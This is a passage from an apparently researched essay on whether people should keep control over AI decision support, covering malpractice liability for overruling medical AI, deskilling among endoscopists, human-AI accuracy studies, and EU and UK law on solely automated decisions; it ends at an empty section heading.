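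Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, presented a hypothetical case to 248 German physicians and to laypeople in Germany and the United States. They surveyed both groups because American juries consist of laypeople, whereas German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the case, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either the standard dose or a different one, and the hospital's AI system had recommended either the dose she received or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

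| Average rating of the doctor's decision | 1,202 US laypeople | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Different dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Different dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues mainly compare doctors who accepted a given recommendation with doctors who rejected it. They find that participants judge a doctor less reasonable for rejecting standard care than for accepting it, but that accepting or rejecting an unusual recommendation makes little difference. However, a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so participants may be objecting to the dose rather than the rejection. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of contradicting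 the AI. Among Americans, contradicting it lowered the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose she gave. Among German physicians, the drop was clear only for the unusual dose (0.76 points), and among German laypeople only for the standard dose (0.30 points).

These penalties are modest. Every average is above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole still thought a careful doctor could have overruled the AI. The study dates from 2023 and 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

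All three experiments have the weaknesses of invented cases. Participants read a short description online, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors, and the patient had always come to harm. None of the experiments tested a doctor who chose not to use an available AI system. Bernstein's comparison group read a case that did not mention AI. If jurors treated such a doctor like the one in that case, she would be safer not looking at the AI's answer (56% sided against the doctor) than looking and disagreeing (73%). Fear of liability could then stop some doctors from using the tool at all, unless the law required it.

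No court appears to have required doctors to use AI yet. David Simon, a law professor quoted in Physicians Practice, says that declining to use AI is not a breach of duty unless enough doctors in the field use it. He expects the standard to change gradually, one subspecialty at a time. Berz describes a similar rule in England. Under a test from a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did, and a 1997 case added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who leaves the AI off is therefore fairly safe while respectable colleagues do the same for defensible reasons. She loses that protection as those colleagues adopt the tool, even if no judge or regulator has ordered her to use it.

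Professional bodies have been cautious too. Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation on AI-assisted colonoscopy because the evidence on long-term outcomes, such as cancer deaths, was so uncertain. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, argues that this guidance could help define reasonable care, and that doctors could cite it to show that the responsibility lies with their organisation. Guidance on how to use AI responsibly does not oblige doctors to use it. Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* predicts that malpractice suits over avoiding AI will become possible once professional groups write AI into their standards of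 care.

### Losing the skill to work unaided

The best-known measurement of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors there look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

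Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these unaided colonoscopies before the AI tool was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had already learned to work alone. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou suspects that other differences remain. She also points out that Budzyń and colleagues don't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which affects how much doctors find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The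 use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against blaming AI alone. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

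| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start, which is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

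Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor who got used to searching less might keep doing so on a day without AI.

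If so, the Polish conditions are closer to what refusing usually involves. A caseworker who sets the score aside for one unusual file will use it again for the next. She has to judge the unusual file with whatever habits she has picked up from using the score, and although she would recover after some months without it, that doesn't help this claimant.

Other studies found that unaided skill held up or improved. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, though doctors may also have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats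 the Polish result as a signal from a single study, which can't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

If this loss of skill is real, it makes refusing the tool more harmful to patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients alone and in 36 with AI. If she switches the AI off because she distrusts it, she finds adenomas in 8 fewer patients per 100. If her unaided rate later drops to 22 and her rate with AI stays at 36, she finds them in 14 fewer. Refusing the AI then does her patients nearly twice as much harm, even though the AI has not improved and the rules have not changed.

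Once a person can no longer do a task acceptably without the tool, she can't in good conscience decline to use it unless she stops doing the task. She may still have the right to work unaided, but that is no longer a real option.

### Better software on the other side

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents such as personal assistants, which count as decision support only if their users approve what they propose. Sharp and colleagues divide agentic inequality into availability (whether someone can get and use an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents a person can run at once). They think agents differ from earlier technology because a rich user can delegate work to many of them, as if directing a workforce, and because agents can compete directly with each other.

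Direct competition can make it harder to refuse a tool. If a landlord's agent negotiates rents, a tenant who won't use an agent has to negotiate with it alone, and one with a cheap agent may also be outmatched. *Agentic Inequality* offers a framework but no new data. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence, including work by Zhu, Imas and Anthropic, that weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations with stronger ones.

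People with weaker agents may have trouble noticing that they are losing out. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $1,000 a month and the landlord would accept as little as $800. Two equally good agents might settle on $900, but if the landlord's agent is better, they might settle on $960. Because that is still $40 below her limit, the tenant may be pleased with her agent. She would discover that it got her a worse deal only if she learned what similar tenants pay. Until then, she has no reason to pay for a better agent or to stop using this one.

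Money affects the quality of people's agents most directly. According to Sharp and colleagues, more capable models usually cost more to run, and companies reserve better planning and reliability for premium tiers. They expect basic agents to be widely available but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal. People with few other resources are also likely to rely more heavily on their agents, so a fault or an outage would hurt them more. Ji made a similar argument about advice.

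But the same paper gives reasons for optimism. A cheap agent may be good enough for most tasks, and one that fills in forms and claims benefits would help most where paperwork is now the obstacle. ChatGPT has also grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that agents could help people against online platforms, which already have great power over their users. To make negotiations less unequal, it discusses a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, but it says a solution is unlikely to come easily.

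Some studies find that less experienced workers gain most from AI, which would narrow gaps between workers. Sharp and colleagues cite several such studies from inside firms, but they doubt that the pattern will last once agents manage whole tasks with little human input. Two colonoscopy trials conflict on who gains most, although they used the same product and the same threshold for experience, 1,000 colonoscopies. In the Norwegian trial, which counted larger polyps, only the inexperienced doctors found more with AI. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the experts' adenoma detection rate rose from 47.3% to 59.9% with AI, while the other doctors did not improve significantly. Experts also did better than novices in the analysis of Claude Code sessions.

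Some differences in use arise because people don't want AI involved, not because they lack money or skill. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The surveys covered seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share preferring that people decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Gaps by education, language region and gender widened.

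So in Switzerland, at least at first, the spread of AI made more people want to refuse it. These are opinions from 2023, and a person who objects to AI in a survey may still use it when her bank or doctor offers nothing else. But they are a reason not to treat every gap in AI use as a disadvantage. If most people who decline AI object to it, free access would help them little, and they would benefit more from a human service that stayed as good as before.

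Blame for overruling an AI is the best supported of the four pressures. Randomised experiments have found it several times, in two countries and among doctors as well as laypeople, though no real verdict has yet confirmed it. The claim that unequal tools make refusal harder still rests mainly on argument. Early negotiation experiments suggest that people with weaker agents get worse deals, but a tenant could lose to a better agent without feeling any pressure to use one of her own.

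## Whether control is worth keeping when the AI decides better

Losing the power to refuse a tool matters less if the tool decides better than its user. A doctor may resent feeling unable to overrule an AI system, but her patients benefit if she would usually have been wrong to overrule it. Whether anyone loses depends on the purpose of her control, and Hille and colleagues found that most medical texts calling for meaningful human control don't state its purpose.

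### Five reasons to want a person

The most common reason for keeping people in control is accuracy. If a caseworker is there to catch mistakes, the agency can only find out where she belongs by measuring the results. She might do the most good by checking every file, or by deciding which kinds of claim the software may handle. If she makes the results worse wherever the agency puts her, it should take her out of the decision process.

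A second reason to keep people in control is that someone has to answer for the harm caused by a wrong decision, and nobody can sensibly blame software. But that person need not handle the individual case. It could be the manager who bought the tool and chose the cut-off, provided everyone knows this in advance. If a claimant only wants to know why he lost his money, a good record of how the software reached its result might be enough.

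Protecting dignity is a stricter requirement, because a person has to make the final decision herself. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, however well it picks its targets. People can feel the same about a machine deciding on end-of-life care or cutting off a family's income. A manager at headquarters who doesn't make the final decision in each case doesn't meet this requirement.

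Control can also be meant for the people affected by a decision. Training the caseworker does not give them that control, because a claimant needs to know enough about the score to challenge it, and the public needs a say in whether the agency uses it.

Finally, a visible human can maintain trust in an institution. A safety driver in a self-driving car might reassure pedestrians even if she prevents no accidents. The appearance of control is enough for this purpose, which is what the sceptics object to.

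An agency might have caseworkers review scores to catch errors or to take responsibility for decisions. If it never says which, it can switch between the two. It can answer evidence that caseworkers add errors by saying they are there to take responsibility. If a caseworker objects to being blamed for a score she had no time to check, the agency can say she was there to catch errors.

### How people and AI do together

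*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, cites a "fundamental theorem of informatics" that a person with a computer outperforms either alone. The experiments have tended not to support this claim.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

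The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments shows both results with AI of the same accuracy:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

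Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on creative work such as writing, though the gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Those experiments used older AI, but medical research has since found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76%, and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

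*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test whether a better design would help. The study's version of GPT-4 compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's, listed where they differed and criticised both. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% if they got the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% if they got it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group. The design removed most of the gap, but the clinicians showed no sign of improving on the AI alone.

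In the newest comparisons, AI far outperforms unaided doctors. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's system, which simulates a panel of experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the first-choice diagnosis from a system called Doctorina matched the reference diagnosis in 123 of 150 primary-care cases. On the 15 most complex cases, Doctorina was right 80% of the time, while physicians were right 37% of the time.

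However, a 2025 study in The Lancet Digital Health, covered in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, found that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Reviews of language models in medicine also leave much unresolved. Feuerriegel (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that LLM assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations over unaided physicians across 15 studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies and concluded that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

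Most of these studies also used written cases, in which someone had already chosen the facts to include. A doctor at the bedside has to notice those facts first. It is fair to conclude that AI alone now often diagnoses a written case better than a doctor does, whether or not the doctor uses AI. It is much less certain that AI would also do better with a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

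### What a reviewer has to do to earn her place

Suppose an AI system decides 100 claims and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer then checks all 100, correcting 4 of the 10 errors but also overriding 6 of the 90 correct decisions. There are now 10 − 4 + 6 = 12 errors, so the claimants would have done better without her review.

If she is there for accuracy, she has to correct more answers than she spoils. With *e* again as the AI's error rate, and *h* and *f* as the shares of its wrong and right answers that she overrides, she earns her place if

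$$eh>(1-e)f,\qquad\text{or}\qquad f<\frac{eh}{1-e}$$

If the AI gets 10% of cases wrong (*e*) and she corrects 40% of its errors (*h*), she may spoil at most about 1 in 22 of its correct answers. If the AI improves and gets only 1 case in 100 wrong, and she still corrects 40% of its errors, that limit falls to about 1 in 250. She could be as careful as ever and still lose her role in the decision because the AI improved.

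A recent study of skin doctors lets us do the same sum with real answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 736 multiple-choice questions, 16 each. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could change their minds. The counts in the paper imply these totals:

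| Who decides | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 |
| Physicians after seeing the AI's answer | 128 |
| AI alone | 92 |
| A perfect judge of when to follow the AI and when to follow the physician | 44 |

The physicians corrected 31 of the AI's errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases where the AI was right. In 61 of those 67 cases, they were initially wrong and didn't adopt the AI's answer. So most of the damage came from too little deference, although they also gave up 17 correct answers when the AI was wrong.

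Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one when they thought a source supported the AI. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none of the sources supported the AI. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, but the results are a reason to be wary of treating citations as a safeguard.

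This study may overstate the AI's lead because its questions came from public collections that the model could have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, the same model with sources got about 62% right, though the format was also harder.

Physicians who knew when to trust themselves would have halved the AI's errors (last row of the table), which is a reason not to dismiss the reviewer too quickly. But those cases are hard to identify. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with a small OpenAI model on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% right. People were right and the model wrong on another 8.9%, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have reached 77.8%. Choosing between them by how confident each was reached only 69.3%,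 partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Before removing the reviewer, an agency should check that she had the knowledge, time and authority to do the job. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* treats all three as conditions of effective oversight. The agency could also let her override the software only when she has a fact it lacked, such as the letter about the sister's loan. She might then correct 3 errors and overturn 1 correct answer. That would leave 8 errors in 100, fewer than with full discretion or with no reviewer.

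Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If each of the 4 errors she corrects would have caused an eviction, and each of the 6 she adds is a recoverable overpayment, she is well worth keeping. The formula therefore has to weight errors by harm, and the agency has to decide how many overpayments are as bad as one eviction. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, treats the reviewer's success rate as something to measure or to state as an assumption. Few of the policies Green collected call for either.

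### The argument that accuracy should prevail

IT之家 reports on a September 2026 paper in the medical journal JAMA in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone will probably do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors with AI. In their view, doctors may therefore eventually have a duty not to intervene, or at least no good reason to. They expect the gap to grow as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill.

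The moral argument against having a doctor review the AI's decisions is that if her review adds errors, some patients will be harmed so that a person can remain in charge. They came to get well and did not agree to this, and most will never know about it. Anyone who wants to keep the review has to name a benefit that justifies the harm.

John Whyte, the association's chief executive, points out that some of the studies were simulations and that some contradict the paper's conclusion. He also cites research in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel answers that the paper is a forecast for four years from now. That is a reasonable answer about the direction of progress, but a hospital needs results from its own patients, not a forecast for 2030, to justify removing its reviewers this year.

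The argument also assumes that the decision has a right answer. Whether a scan shows a tumour does, but which of two families should get the last emergency grant does not. In the grant case, "the AI decides better" can only mean that it applies somebody's priorities more consistently. This may be an improvement on a tired caseworker, but people still have to set the priorities.

### Someone to answer for it

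Suppose the AI is more accurate than a person and its errors are no worse. One argument for still having people decide is that someone must be responsible. *Don't blame me* is an experiment on whether a person can stay responsible while software narrows her choices.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 people videos from a delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject all the actions. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it.

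People allowed only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those allowed two felt about as responsible as those allowed six. People did not blame the developer significantly more when they had only one action, so the responsibility they no longer felt did not simply shift to the developer.

Accuracy followed the same pattern, rising only when the AI left people a single action. People with two options did no better than people with six. In this task, the software made the drone safer only by removing the choice that made its overseer feel responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require an overseer in such a design.

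The result for two options is encouraging, but it comes from volunteers with an imaginary drone, and designers could easily abuse it. A designer could offer one sensible action and one hopeless one, and the overseer might still feel responsible for a choice she never really had. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible, which, under the tracing condition at least, requires a person to understand the system as well as accept the blame.

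Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that having a clinician review the AI's output moves responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors. So the need to hold someone responsible doesn't justify keeping a reviewer on every case. The people who chose the system, tested it and set its limits can answer for its error rate and work to reduce it. A reviewer who only approves what she is shown can do neither. A reviewer should stay if she has a real choice to make and can answer for it.

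Dignity gives the caseworker a better claim to control, because it concerns how an institution treats someone as well as what it decides. A man about to lose his income may want to explain himself to a person who can understand what losing it would mean. This is reasonable even if it doesn't make the right decision more likely. The caseworker could provide some of this without having the final word, by meeting him, asking about the deposit, entering his answer and explaining the result. But if nothing he tells her can change the outcome, the meeting is only for show, and he would be right to feel insulted. She needs at least the power to halt the decision and have someone review it.

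That power may reduce accuracy. In the invented example, the reviewer adds 2 errors per 100 cases, and people will disagree about whether being heard is worth that. Since the dignity at stake is the claimant's, his view should count for more than the agency's or the caseworker's. Some people would choose the 10% risk of error with no conversation, as a patient waiting for a scan result very likely would.

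### Errors that everyone shares

The remaining reply accepts accuracy as the goal but argues that an average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose that a hundred benefits offices each wrongly stop 10 in every 100 payments. If caseworkers decide alone, their mistakes are scattered, because one is suspicious of cash deposits and another is careless on Fridays. If every office uses the same score, the error rate could be identical, but the mistakes may fall on the same kind of claimant everywhere. Such a claimant would get the same wrong answer on appeal to another office, and caseworkers who compared notes would be reassured by their agreement. Anthropic's farming trial showed how easily one agent's preference can move many experts the same way.

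One advantage of a shared error is that a developer can correct it everywhere at once. But someone has to discover it first, and that takes judgment that doesn't depend on the model.

There is good evidence that people can improve decisions even when AI outperforms most of them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but simulated groups that mixed people and models were the most accurate, because the two made different kinds of mistakes and people often knew the answer when the AI failed.

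That study used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and people may have less to add now. In the Doctorina study, all five AI systems missed the diagnosis in 8 of the 150 cases. Doctorina missed 27, and even if each of the other four had missed half of all the cases, all five would have failed together only about twice by chance. So the systems tended to fail on the same patients. But every physician who answered was also wrong in 7 of those 8 cases, while at least one of the other four systems was right in 19 of the 27 cases Doctorina missed. For written cases, a second model may now be a better check than a physician, and it costs much less. People still have an advantage when they have information that no model received.

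Independence is also easy to lose. The Max Planck researchers combined separate diagnoses, but a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before giving her own. The clinician can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 of their cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinician who goes first and takes the AI's agreement as confirmation is therefore relying partly on her own opinion.

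*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a related mistake, in which people treat the AI's advice as separate evidence although it rests on facts they have already considered. The caseworker, for example, doubts a man a little because he missed an appointment. She then sees a high score and doubts him much more, but the score is high because of the same missed appointment, so she has counted it twice. In the model, this double counting can leave people worse off with a weak AI than with no AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes radiologists who also treated the AI's signal as independent of their own and gained nothing on average from having it.

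Guarding against shared errors therefore doesn't require a person to judge every file. Blind review of a random sample, which measures how often a tool is wrong, can also uncover these errors. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and the software misreads one kind of claim, which affects 200 of them. If caseworkers judge 500 random files without seeing the software's answers, about ten of the misread claims will be among them. If the caseworkers get even six of those right, someone looking through the disagreements has a fair chance of seeing what the six have in common. The caseworkers' own errors needn't harm anyone, because a third person can settle each disagreement before the decision goes out.

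The other 9,500 claimants still benefit from whatever accuracy the software offers. But the agency would still need caseworkers who can judge a whole file unaided, and after a few years they will have that skill only if the agency has kept giving them whole files to judge.

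## When the law treats a person as the one who decides

An agency has a legal reason to involve its caseworkers in every decision, whether or not they can still judge a file. Many laws give people extra rights only when a decision is solely automated, so involving a caseworker can remove those rights. Twenty of the 41 policies in Green's collection have this limit, and California's rules on automated decisions have a similar one.

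Suppose the benefits office is in Britain, and its software stops payments whenever the score passes 80, without anyone reading the file. The agency must tell the claimant about the decision, let him respond, let him contest it, and have a person review it if he asks. Now suppose the agency adds the caseworker, who opens the score, sees 87 and orders the stop. If the law treats her as the one who decided, the claimant loses all four safeguards, although his payments stop either way.

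He can still appeal under benefits law, and Counsel, a magazine for barristers, notes that claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. But he has given something up in exchange for the caseworker's involvement, which benefits him only if she reads his file.

### "Solely" in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a man's benefits is clearly a decision with such effects, so whether Article 22(1) covers it depends on whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

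European data protection regulators stated in guidelines they endorsed in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for a person. They rejected a literal reading, under which one click by the caseworker would defeat the right. The reviewer must provide more than token oversight, have the authority and competence to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data. The caseworker with eighty files a day has the authority, but she never considers the letter about the sister's loan, so on the regulators' reading her agency is making solely automated decisions. Courts take such guidelines seriously but don't have to follow them.

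If Article 22(1) applies, the decision is forbidden unless an exception covers it. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* lists the three exceptions: the decision is needed for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises the decision.

### When the score is the decision

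In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a company that supplies a score can be the one making the decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision about her, not SCHUFA.

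The judges disagreed. They held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The judges also noted that if only the lender made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked. She could ask the lender, but it might not know.

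This ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. The test is how strongly the people who receive a score draw on it, even if they have the right to ignore it. If the benefits office stops payments on 96 of every 100 files that score above 80, and on 2 of every 100 that score below, its caseworkers probably draw strongly on the score.

The ruling concerned one company selling scores to others for decisions about contracts, so a court would have to extend it to cover an agency that scores its own claimants. The gap that worried the judges is smaller in that case, because the claimant can put all his questions to one body. The judges also did not say how heavily a decision must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A court that looked only at how often decisions matched the scores would treat careful and careless offices alike. That might not be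 a bad result for claimants, who could then demand an explanation of the score even from a careful office.

### Uber's drivers

Dutch courts and regulators have applied Article 22 to ride-hailing companies, some of which have their European headquarters in the Netherlands. An early ruling went against one of them, Ola. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the drivers' lawyer believed it was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under the article.

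A harder case followed in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges disagreed because Uber had not shown what the staff knew or how they had reached their conclusions. They considered the staff's role little more than symbolic.

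The largest fine, €824,990,000, came in a simpler case. The Dutch data protection authority imposed it on Uber in August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, writes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions counted as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". Uber had also told drivers too little about the decisions.

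Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Toby Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the appeal judges accept that people reviewed some of the suspensions, they will have to consider the quality of those reviews, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023. So far, companies can learn from the fine that they risk a penalty if they have no reviewer, but little about whether a reviewer with six minutes per file would be enough.

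### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decision-making. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

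Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B keeps a partial ban on such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C contains the four safeguards that the claimant in the automated office had. Article 22D lets ministers specify, in regulations approved by Parliament, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

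For the caseworker with eighty files, profiling produced almost the whole decision, so her involvement is probably not meaningful. In Germany, that finding could make the decision to stop the claimant's payments unlawful. In Britain, the agency could usually keep stopping payments this way if it gave the claimant the safeguards, so the British test mostly determines what the agency must do for him after the decision.

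The same Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approved every recommendation unread would still have had that opportunity. This test reflects the permissive view of control because it depends only on what the officer could have done, while the other test in the same section depends on what a person contributes.

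The regulator will supply most of the detail of the main test. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance that defines "decision" broadly, as any conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what happens to someone. By that standard, choosing which forty files reach the caseworker's desk might be a decision too. According to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, software does not count as making a decision if it only applies a rule a person has already set, such as refusing certain types of payment card. This could create an odd incentive. If the agency wrote a rule to stop payments after one missed appointment, and software applied it without any assessment, the claimant might have fewer rights than if software had scored his whole record.

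The draft also recognises that the same decision, such as freezing a bank account, can be serious for one person and trivial for another. The regulator advises organisations that can't reliably tell who would be seriously affected to give everyone the safeguards. This advice suits benefits decisions well, since an agency rarely knows which claimants have savings.

When it audits organisations, the regulator expects reviewers to have enough knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the AI. Its guide *Human review* warns that automation bias, or a system nobody can interpret, can stop a review from being meaningful. The experiments on advised decisions are therefore relevant to the legal test. If reviewers accept most planted errors, an agency will struggle to argue that its reviews are meaningful, however many it conducts.

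Many organisations seem not to know whether the law treats their decisions as solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to an article on the legal directory Chambers. As a result, applicants were missing safeguards they were owed. The group was small, and the regulator did not choose it to represent all British firms, but nothing suggests that benefits offices are better informed.

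The Information Commission replaced the ICO in September 2026. Its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Until the final version appears, agencies have a statutory test that lists one factor, and draft guidance on applying it.

### A review before the decision or after it

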